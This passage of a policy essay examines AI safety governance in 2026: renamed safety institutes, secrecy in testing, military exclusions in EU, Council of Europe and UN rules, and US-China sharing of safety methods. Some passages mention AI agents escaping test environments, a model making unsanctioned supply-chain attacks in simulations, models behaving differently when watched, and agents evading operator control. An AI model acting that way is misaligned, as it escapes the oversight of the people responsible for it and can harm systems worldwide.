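Money and political protection may matter even more. A government hostile to the word "safety" could have closed the American institute, but it kept the testing under another name. In Britain, the £27 million for alignment came after the renaming. In July 2026 the government broke up the institute's old department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*). Ministers would probably pay less attention to an independent research centre. The move also carries some risk, because the Cabinet Office took charge of spreading AI through the civil service and will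 not always welcome reasons for delay.

This reply works well for tests of what an attacker could do with a model, but less well for tests of whether an army should use one, because in that case the security agencies are the customers. Khlaaf, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, fears that superficial checks "under the banner of security" will clear systems before they are ready. Khlaaf wants evaluations to be independent of the companies as well. Both kinds of independence are hard to achieve, since the companies have the models and the armed forces know how they will use them, but accident investigators in aviation manage something similar.

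### Washington in 2026

The Trump administration relied increasingly on security powers during 2026. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. Within weeks, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now licenses models in practice.

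Thirty days of early access to a new model can serve both defence and attack. An agency that learns what the model can do to its networks has time to repair them before criminals get the model. During that month, it can also use the model against networks whose owners have had no warning.

Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures. Members of Congress attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc", while the companies offered ideas that would preserve their federal contracts. This makes the measures hard to judge from outside, since a company might agree to one because it is a useful safeguard or simply to please a customer.

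The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only machines that surpass humans, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

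The administration had removed "safety" from the name of its own institute but was asking companies to create safety teams. Starr would not like the order of events, though, because the companies have to hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check against. The companies also choose their own auditors.

On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to lead this work under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Lutnick had intended CAISI, a civilian body, to be the industry's main contact in government. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which was already using Mythos. He can presumably get those agencies to share what they know about threats, but some of them also have reason to want models that can break into foreign networks.

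### What secrecy costs

Safety research depends on publication more than most security work does. Other researchers need to see how a test was run to find its mistakes, such as a scoring rule that rewards a program for calling everything unsafe. Developers also need to hear about one another's failures. After the July incident, the British institute reported what its agents had done and how it had changed its security. It then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations and reported in September that the model made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. A company that reads both reports can test its own agents for the same fault. If the institute had classified the incident, other laboratories might have discovered the problem only through their own accidents.

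Withholding part of the evidence can also mislead people about the rest. METR, a group that evaluates the risks of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the danger from misalignment in its models was low. After seeing examples that the public version left out, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In the November hearing, the MP Liam Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham's principles for AI include rapid reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories.

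Military use adds a second layer of secrecy to the companies' own. The AI Now Institute gives the example of Lavender and Gospel, systems that Israel used to select targets in Gaza. Nobody has published evaluations of them, so outsiders cannot check claims about their precision against a measured error rate. The same would be true of a language model on a classified network, even if the Pentagon tested it thoroughly.

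Some secrecy is still justified. Publishing an unrepaired flaw or the answers to a test on nerve agents would help attackers. Publishing every detail of an alignment test may also make it less useful, because later models could learn to recognise it. A government can often withhold such details and still describe the method, the failure rate and what went wrong. The British institute usually does something like this.

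The American government has been more secretive about its arrangements with the companies. In early November it was refusing to disclose information about the framework for testing models before release, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A description of who tests the models, for how long and against what standard seems unlikely to help an attacker, though the results of some tests may well be too dangerous to publish.

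## Laws and international bodies that leave out the military

Unlike the American framework, the European Union's rules on AI are binding and a regulator can enforce them, but they do not cover armed forces. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and the scientific panel that the United Nations created to assess the technology do not cover them either. States discuss military AI in separate meetings, which have produced many statements of principle but no binding agreement.

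### The EU's AI Act

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to both ministries and private contractors.

*Recital 24*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, justifies excluding defence on the grounds that defence policy has its own chapter in the EU's founding treaty and that international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI that armies use to kill. It justifies excluding national security on the grounds that this is the sole responsibility of the member states.

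The Commission's original 2021 proposal excluded only systems for "military purposes". National governments then widened the exclusion. ECNL (2022), a law group that represents non-profit organisations, noted that the EU treaties refer to "military" and "defence" implications separately, so adding "defence" to the exclusion can exempt more systems.

The governments' main motive probably had little to do with war. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the national security exception covers only what a state does itself, so EU law applies when a government obliges private companies to help. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) describes the AI Act's wording as the member states' response to that ruling, and argues that the wording conflicts with the court's case law. A future judgment could therefore bring some private surveillance work back under EU law.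 It would be much less likely to do the same for a targeting system, because the treaty basis for excluding defence is stronger.

### One model under the EU rules

The Act distinguishes a "model", which is the trained network, from a "system", which is a product built with it. The military exclusion mentions only systems. If a company sells a general-purpose language model to the public and a contractor later adapts it to rank targets for an army, the company therefore keeps its duties for the public model.

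| Step | Does the Act apply? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases the model | Yes | Document it and inform firms that build on it. If it poses systemic risks, also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack |
| A firm turns it into recruitment software | Yes | Manage risks, allow human oversight and check compliance before sale |
| The contractor adapts it only for the army | No | None for the targeting system |
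| The police borrow the army's system | Yes | The police must make sure that it complies |
| The contractor sells one system to both | Yes, except for the army's use | The contractor must make the system comply |

EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists the documentation duties in its summary of the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the duties for models with systemic risk, which include the most capable ones. The rules on models became enforceable in August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Some rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, do not apply yet.

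The last two rows follow the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Even temporary civilian use brings a military system under the Act. A company that sells face-recognition software to both police and intelligence agencies must make the software comply, but an agency that uses it to gather intelligence is exempt.

According to Verfassungsblog, suppliers with both civilian and military customers will probably build two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. But a compliant version could serve both unless the military customer wanted something that the Act forbids or makes impractical.

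If an army's targeting system fails because of a fault in the underlying model, the EU AI Act does not require the army to tell the company that made the model or the European Commission. The company may then go on selling a model with the same fault to hospitals. It is also unclear whether the Act applies to a model that a company trains for an army and never offers to the public. The text of the military exclusion does not mention models, but a government would surely argue that the Act cannot interfere with its national security.

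### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states to ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it has two exclusions that work differently from each other.

According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, a state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. "Matters relating to national defence" fall outside the treaty altogether. The drafters took that phrase from the Council's Statute, which excludes national defence from the Council's remit.

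*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Babická and Giacomin, 2024) reports that the European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion in the treaty to match the AI Act. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the treaty's exemptions as the usual ones "necessary to satisfy multiple nations".

Babická and Giacomin reply that the Council's human rights law has always applied to the military. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states suspend some rights in wartime, which would be pointless if the convention did not apply in war. They are right, and the explanatory report states that international law still covers AI in defence. However, the exclusion removes the AI treaty's specific duties, such as assessing risks before something goes wrong.

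The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* has 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Israel and Japan, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The treaty does not become binding until it has five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states, as the legal journal eucrim explains. The database shows only one, by the EU, which is not a member state. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May.

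### The UN panel and global dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI and limited both to the "non-military domain". The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 experts, who write a yearly report summarizing research on AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss policy.

By 2024, international statements on AI customarily left out the military. That year the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions without a vote, one sponsored by the United States on safe and trustworthy AI and one sponsored by China on helping poorer countries develop the technology. Both covered only the non-military domain. The two countries evidently agreed that a general discussion of AI should not cover their armed forces. Another reason for the limit is that the UN already has separate bodies for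 disarmament.

The panel can therefore report that models behave differently when a situation looks like a test, but its mandate does not cover what this means for a model that advises a general. Despite this limit, the United States voted against the panel's members when the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, joined only by Paraguay.

### The military track

There is no global agreement on military AI, only several overlapping sets of non-binding principles, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. The oldest talks concern lethal autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. States began these talks in 2013 and in 2016 gave an expert group a mandate to recommend rules. In 2019 the group endorsed guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies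 to these weapons and that designers should assess and reduce risks. It considered a new treaty, a political declaration, changes to existing law and no new law, but it works by consensus, so a few states can keep it from choosing. In 2023 states gave it a mandate to draft elements of an instrument by 2026 but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

Much of the difficulty in regulating autonomous weapons has come from how they are defined. The American definition covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Critics say this could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. Another influential definition requires a system to expand its own capabilities beyond human expectations, without human intervention. That would leave out nearly everything armies use now, so a state can support a ban on such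 weapons without giving up any it has.

The General Assembly has also adopted resolutions on military AI, though they do not bind states. One from December 2024, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked states for their views. Russia and North Korea voted against it. A year later more than 150 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia opposed it.

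The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits cover much more than autonomous weapons, including intelligence analysis and software that advises commanders.

| Summit | Text | Who endorsed it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Israel attended but did not sign; the hosts did not invite Russia |
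| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 states, including the United States | China attended but did not sign; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 states present, including Britain, France and Germany | The United States and China |

The United States issued its own political declaration on military AI at the first summit. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

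Leaving the military out of civilian AI agreements has not made military agreements easier to reach. The text from the summit in The Hague was vague enough for both the United States and China to endorse, but neither would sign the later one in A Coruña, even though it was non-binding. The A Coruña text affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, recommended testing and risk assessment, and asked states to share information about their oversight only where national security allowed.

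### Whether exclusion made agreement possible

Supporters of the exclusions can argue that a partial agreement is better than none, because states that would never let outsiders inspect their armed forces can still accept rules on recruitment software or a joint report on the science. This is plausible, but nobody can test it, because no comparable agreement includes the military. The treaty's single ratification and the American vote against the UN panel suggest that excluding the military is not enough to win states' support, even if it is necessary.

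In the EU and the Council of Europe, the drafters also had less choice than their critics sometimes imply, because the exclusion of defence mostly follows an existing limit on the organisations' powers. Neither has general authority over its members' armies, so a law regulating weapons and targeting would have faced a serious legal challenge. But the exclusion of national security goes beyond the existing limit, because governments asked for more freedom than the EU's court had allowed them.

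### The weakest rules for the riskiest uses

The AI Act sets stricter standards for software that sorts job applications than for software that picks out people as military targets. Targeting software is still subject to the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians and disproportionate harm to them. States that have joined Protocol I of the Geneva Conventions must also review new weapons before using them. But each state does its own review and need not publish it, and a general-purpose model that summarises intelligence may not count as a weapon.

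Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputes the idea that military AI has no rules. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Gambula as saying that procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory" for defence systems. This is a fair correction, since armies care whether their equipment works. But their standards mainly serve the buyer, whereas civilian product law also protects people who never chose to be near the product.

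The separation between military and civilian AI is also incomplete. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace group PAX points to face recognition, which firms sell to both security services and civilian customers. The Act requires a military system to comply when it enters civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi thinks this is too late, because by then a regulator cannot fully examine how the developers collected the data or what they assumed. A regulator could refuse a system whose history nobody can document, but only if it knows that the system has moved into civilian use.

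The EU itself pays for some of this development. Besliu describes two European Defence Fund projects, one worth €18 million for AI that can work with scarce military data and one worth €13.5 million for automated responses to cyberattacks on military networks. The companies involved include Hensoldt and Indra, which do both civilian and military business. A Commission spokesperson said the fund's role ends with research and development, and no EU institution has authority to track the systems afterwards. This doesn't show that anyone has misused them, but it means the EU might not find out if someone did.

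The exclusion also matters for developers. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, argues that a European laboratory that refused military work would have "only its contract to stand on", since no AI regulator could help it. Constantin is right that the AI Act would give the laboratory no support, but somewhat overstates the contrast with America. Anthropic had no help from an AI regulator either and relied on free speech and procurement law. A European company could presumably invoke its own country's equivalents.

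### Safety findings that stay on one side

These arrangements create no formal channel for passing safety findings between civilian researchers and the military. An officer can read the UN panel's report or a published alignment study, but no rule requires an army to check whether a newly discovered fault affects its own systems, or to report faults that civilian developers ought to know about. The lack of a reporting rule is more serious, because most military experience isn't public, while most civilian research is.

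Civilian regulators and military customers can even reward opposite behaviour. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to ban systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the developer has taken adequate precautions against misuse. The amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists "refusal training" among the possible precautions. Two months later the D.C. Circuit ruled that training Claude to hold certain values could make Anthropic a supply-chain risk to the Pentagon. Both cases involve the same technique, though the subjects are very different. A company that trains one model for both markets may have to satisfy a regulator who wants more refusals and a military customer who wants fewer.

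### Researchers as arms controllers

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want AI researchers involved at every stage of regulating military AI. They argue that defence officials led the early work on the rules with little scientific advice, and that armed forces themselves complain that they lack the expertise to update their doctrine. Researchers could be particularly useful on definitions, since they can tell diplomats which properties a tester could measure and which are science fiction.

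Fujimoto and Benz go further and want researchers to develop the technical basis for arms control. One task would be to work out which parts of a military system, such as its weights, code, training data or logs, inspectors could examine without learning too much else. Another would be to monitor the computing power that goes into military AI. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military systems than in AI generally, and propose experiments to test this.

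An army could get around limits on military computing, however, by adapting a public model. Adapting a finished model takes comparatively little computing power, so the army could stay far below the limit and still get a very capable system. To close this loophole, a treaty would have to count civilian training too. Fujimoto and Benz confine their proposal to military systems partly to avoid this requirement.

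Fujimoto and Benz's argument about accidents is more persuasive. If an AI-controlled weapon attacks the wrong target, the government responsible has to convince its rival that the attack was a mistake. AI failures are hard to explain, and nobody can easily promise that they won't happen again. Experts on both sides who already understood how such systems fail could make the explanation more credible. Fujimoto and Benz cite the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together to reduce the nuclear danger, as a model for contact between these experts.

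Fujimoto and Benz also recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warning. They ask whether a military AI could permit such disobedience, and suggest that each country has an interest in its adversary keeping humans in control. The United States and China accepted the principle of human control over nuclear weapons in 2024, but they have agreed on little else about military AI.

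Fujimoto and Benz report several objections to arms control in general. Besides exposing secrets to inspectors, an agreement might upset a balance of power that was preventing war. Some critics also think treaties are futile because they leave the underlying conflict of interests unresolved.

The Biological Weapons Convention lends some support to these doubts. It bans the weapons, but after decades of negotiation it still has no formal verification system. Biological research is hard to monitor because private companies as well as governments do it, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has peaceful uses. AI has all these problems, and software is easier to hide than a laboratory. Traditional arms control is in trouble too, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

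Fujimoto and Benz concede that greater transparency about military AI looks unachievable at present, and reply that this makes the risks more urgent. But urgency doesn't make a treaty easier to verify. They offer a better fallback, which is that states could start with confidence-building measures, in which they share information without limiting anyone's weapons. For example, agreeing on how to test a targeting model for unfamiliar terrain would reveal much less than opening the model to inspectors.

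But to give useful advice about real systems, researchers would need classified information, which could bring the restrictions on their work that Simmons-Edler and colleagues hope to prevent. Universities would have to keep the advisers' work separate from ordinary research. Expertise also cannot replace political will. Nothing in the A Coruña text was technically difficult to do, but the two countries with the most advanced AI still declined to sign it.

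## Sharing safety methods with a rival

States that cannot agree to limit a weapon sometimes help each other keep it under control. The most cited example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s, during the arms race, the United States told the Soviet Union about these locks. Some researchers hope that the United States could share AI safety methods with China in the same way, without strengthening China's armed forces.

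### Locks on nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon explodes as intended only if the right electrical signals reach its detonators. A permissive action link is a switch that blocks those signals until someone enters a code. Soldiers can guard, move and mount the weapon without knowing the code. Their superiors send it only after deciding to allow the weapon's use. A thief who tried one four-digit code a minute would get through all 10,000 in a week, so later versions use longer codes and disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. Designers also moved the lock deep inside the weapon, where trying to bypass it would probably ruin the weapon first.

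In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, including those assigned to allied forces, because officials worried that a rogue officer or an ally might use one without permission. They had the same worry about Soviet weapons, because an unauthorised launch could kill as many Americans as one that Moscow had ordered.

Accounts differ on how much the United States shared. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) states that it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks. The best-known disclosure was a public speech at the University of Michigan in December 1962, in which John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks only in general terms. It is less clear what American officials and scientists told their Soviet counterparts in private, or whether the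 Soviet Union, which developed its own controls, used what it learned. The episode is good evidence that a state can safely tell a rival that a safety device exists and roughly how it works, but weaker evidence that it can safely hand over a design.

Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons why the United States could be so open. Both countries clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. These locks were switches in the arming circuit and had little to do with how a bomb produces its explosion.

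That changed once the lock became part of the weapon's design. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had refused to share the technology with China and the Bush administration had refused to share it with Pakistan, partly because they feared revealing too much about American weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden "kill switch".

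### How far the comparison goes

Some AI safety lessons are easy to share. For example, the British institute's accident in July 2026 suggests that hacking tests should be cut off from the internet. That advice can be given in one sentence and doesn't make anyone's model more capable. It also benefits the country that gives it, because an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in Shanghai can attack computers in London.

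Other methods are more like the later locks. A country that shared an improved form of RLHF, for example, would also give its rival a way to make models more useful.

Engineers could also test a lock and be fairly sure that it worked. But Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that even the leading AI scientists don't know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. The United States therefore has no finished device to give away. Cooperation would mean exchanging unfinished research or doing it together, and either would involve much more contact than one speech.

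A permissive action link protects only against unauthorised use, so a dictator can still order a nuclear attack. It may even make nuclear weapons more usable, because a leader who trusts the locks can distribute the weapons to more units. A method that made AI reliably obedient would probably have a similar effect.

### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues try to work out which safety research rivals could share with the least danger. They name four risks.

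- *Advancing capabilities everywhere.* Safety research can make models more capable as a side effect, as RLHF did, and a state that wanted such gains for itself would not want to spread them.
- *Helping the rival more.* The state that is behind may learn more from joint work than the leader does, or get access to people and computers it would otherwise lack.
- *Exposing secrets.* To estimate what an AI hacker could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need to know that infrastructure in detail, and few governments would show it to an adversary.
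- *Opening a way to do harm.* A partner could hide a back door in shared software or misuse shared computers.

They then assess four areas of research against these risks.

| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** (checking claims about AI) | Unlikely, though some methods might reveal new properties of a model | Avoidable if both sides already know the facts they are checking | Possible, because inspectors may see a data centre's hardware and security | A rival could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
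| **Protocols** (agreed procedures and standards) | Unlikely, because they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable | Little, though states may bend standards to suit themselves |
| **Infrastructure** (shared computers and software) | Possible, because the tools suit many kinds of research | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or hidden back doors |
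| **Evaluations** (tests of ability and safety) | Mostly indirect, when developers start aiming at the test | Possible, through techniques that bring out a model's full ability | Likely for hacking, unlikely for bias or false statements | Little from shared questions, more from joint tests of real models |

Verification and protocols are the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals, because rivals can work on them without telling each other anything new about their technology. A verifier only confirms or refutes a specific claim, such as that a developer used a particular dataset, whereas an evaluator tries to discover something about a model, such as what data its developer used. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed on in advance. (The United States and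 Russia have both since left the treaty.) Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws in them.

Evaluations are riskier to share because a tester has to get the best possible performance out of a model. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A country that wants a dangerous ability can also use a test for it to check whether each new model is getting closer.

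The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a closer precedent for verification research than the permissive action link. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of checking a limit on the size of such explosions. Sharing a way to measure weapons did not improve anyone's weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, such work helped advance arms control agreements.

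Their ranking rests on informed judgement and covers only risk, because they did not try to compare the benefits. The omission matters because protocols are safe in that they record what both countries already know, which also means they can't teach either country a new safety method. They might still get a careless developer to use an old one. Two of the authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Western and Chinese scientists and so has an interest in cooperation.

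### Scientists

American researchers already write more papers with Chinese colleagues than with colleagues from any other country. Bucknall and colleagues find the same in AI safety, where China overtook Britain as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner in 2017 and stayed ahead. But Americans wrote a large majority of their safety papers without a foreign co-author. The figures also leave out 2023 and 2024, because the data were incomplete, so they cover little of the period in which governments began to treat frontier models as strategic assets.

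China now has more safety research of its own to share. The number of Chinese papers on frontier safety more than doubled within a year, by Concordia AI's count. Sheehan considers the field newer in China than in the United States but thinks breakthroughs could come from either country.

The Safe AI Forum organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023 and produce joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Participants at a meeting in Venice later that year recommended research on verification. Researchers from both countries also contributed to the Singapore Consensus of 2025, a list of research priorities grouped into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems in use.

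These statements show that scientists on both sides worry about many of the same dangers, despite the confusion over *anquan*. They do not bind either government, and few of the signatories decide what a company or an army builds.

### Governments

Official contacts have been rarer and have often concerned military AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a May 2024 meeting in Geneva on military applications, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes the mismatch to China treating the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once did, while the United States treated them as a matter of national security and risk.

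In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that the two leaders also agreed not to integrate AI into nuclear command and control, but the American summary of the meeting does not include that commitment. A country could follow the summary's wording and still use AI to detect missiles, rank targets and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision.

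Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the meetings as the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for these alerts.

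The two governments used different names for the talks. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". That difference is harmless, but neither text defines "incident", which could cause real trouble. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether Washington would have to report such an event to Beijing. Bucknall and colleagues recommend that countries agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be and what information they should pass on. The channel may be of little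 use until the two governments do so.

The talks came closer to covering safety methods in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The narrower version would let a drone choose and attack a single vehicle on its own. It would also let an officer approve an AI's plan without reading it.

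Even so, this is more than the two countries were willing to sign in A Coruña nine months earlier. They seem to find it easier to make vague promises to each other than to join 35 other states in endorsing a detailed text.

Officials' ability to use these openings depends on the agencies behind them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' approval gives "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through.

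### Safety in parallel

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that binding agreements are possible now. In July 2026 he proposed "AI safety in parallel" instead. Each country would make its own AI safer because it thought its own security required it, whatever the other did. The two countries would meet to compare methods and show each other what they were doing.

One of the meetings' two purposes would be to improve safety in both countries, mainly by sharing ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator's control. Sheehan thinks Americans could also learn from China's AI rules, which require registration and testing and rely on technical standards that experts keep revising, though he does not want Americans to copy the rules' political content.

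The other purpose is to reduce the fear that drives a race. If American officials know nothing about Chinese safeguards, they will assume there are none, and Chinese officials will assume the same about American ones. Sheehan doesn't expect either side to believe the other's promises, but he argues that experts can tell over several meetings whether their counterparts have thought hard about a risk or are reciting a prepared line. Officials can learn this way what the other government understands, but they have to infer from its interests whether it will act.

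This argument is persuasive but incomplete, because the officials in the talks may know little about the most dangerous systems. A Chinese or American official could describe the testing of civilian models honestly and in detail without knowing what their own military does. Under Sheehan's plan, each side would learn how seriously the other takes civilian safety but would have to guess about military systems.

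Sheehan also disagrees with Bucknall and colleagues about testing. He calls it one of the most valuable things to share, while they rate evaluations among the harder areas. The disagreement is partly about how much detail to share. Sheehan suggests that if technical exchanges are too risky, officials should discuss broader approaches to testing, which amounts to sharing a protocol instead of an evaluation. Two governments could agree that developers should test whether each frontier model can help with pathogens before releasing it, and roughly how to do so, without exchanging the test questions or the techniques that bring out a model's best performance.

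### Whether it would speed the rival up

The most obvious objection to sharing safety methods with a rival is that it makes the rival stronger. Sheehan argues that if a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it, but that it should keep the technique to itself if the percentages were reversed.

That rule is sensible but hard to apply, because there is no common scale for the two quantities. It also leaves out how the rival reacts. Suppose "25 per cent safer" means a quarter fewer accidents for each system in use. If the rival feels reassured and deploys a third more systems, the number of accidents is back where it started. In race models, too, shared safety knowledge may encourage haste. The rule also ignores military usefulness, which hardly matters for a method that keeps models from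 helping terrorists make a virus, but matters a lot for one that makes agents carry out long tasks reliably.

Former American officials offer another answer in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), arguing that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They are probably right, and the argument may be necessary to win support at home. But a Chinese official who reads it will conclude that the Americans are coming to gather intelligence, and will tell them less.

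### Alignment in the service of repression

An authoritarian government can use alignment methods for its own purposes. A developer can make a chatbot politically loyal through ordinary RLHF with raters who know the party line. The mathematics is the same whether the raters penalize answers that explain how to make nerve gas or answers that criticize the government.

A government could use AI agents for censorship, but it could do more serious harm by using them to read private messages, pick out dissidents and direct the police. The people under surveillance would be worse off if the agents followed orders more reliably.

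Chinese regulation shows how closely the two purposes can be connected. According to Sheehan, the early rules were meant to protect the state's control of information. Regulators later used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content, restrict companion chatbots and begin to set safeguards for AI agents. An American who helped improve the testing system would help with all of these, including the control of information.

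How much harm that would do depends on what China lacks. It does not need foreign help to train a loyal chatbot, because the basic methods have been public for years and Chinese developers already use them. Sheehan's main candidates for sharing are tests for dangerous abilities, which would also add little to censorship. A test for pathogen design, for example, is no use against dissidents. A test of whether an agent evades its operator's control is a harder case, since a secret police force would want to run it too. But there is still a good reason to share that test, because an agent that escapes its operators in China could harm people everywhere.

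The objection is strongest against research on making trained behaviour permanent. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1, a model whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek had published, to remove its political censorship. A method that made refusals survive retraining would help stop terrorists from misusing a model they had downloaded. It would also let a government make its censorship permanent in models that people all over the world use. A democracy with such a method would have reason to hesitate before sharing it.

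### Safety as a way to hold China back

Many people in China suspect that American concern about safety is a tactic. Asia Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. They expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks.

They were right about the controls. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. When Bessent described the agreement on human involvement in an interview, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether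 it was really about safety.

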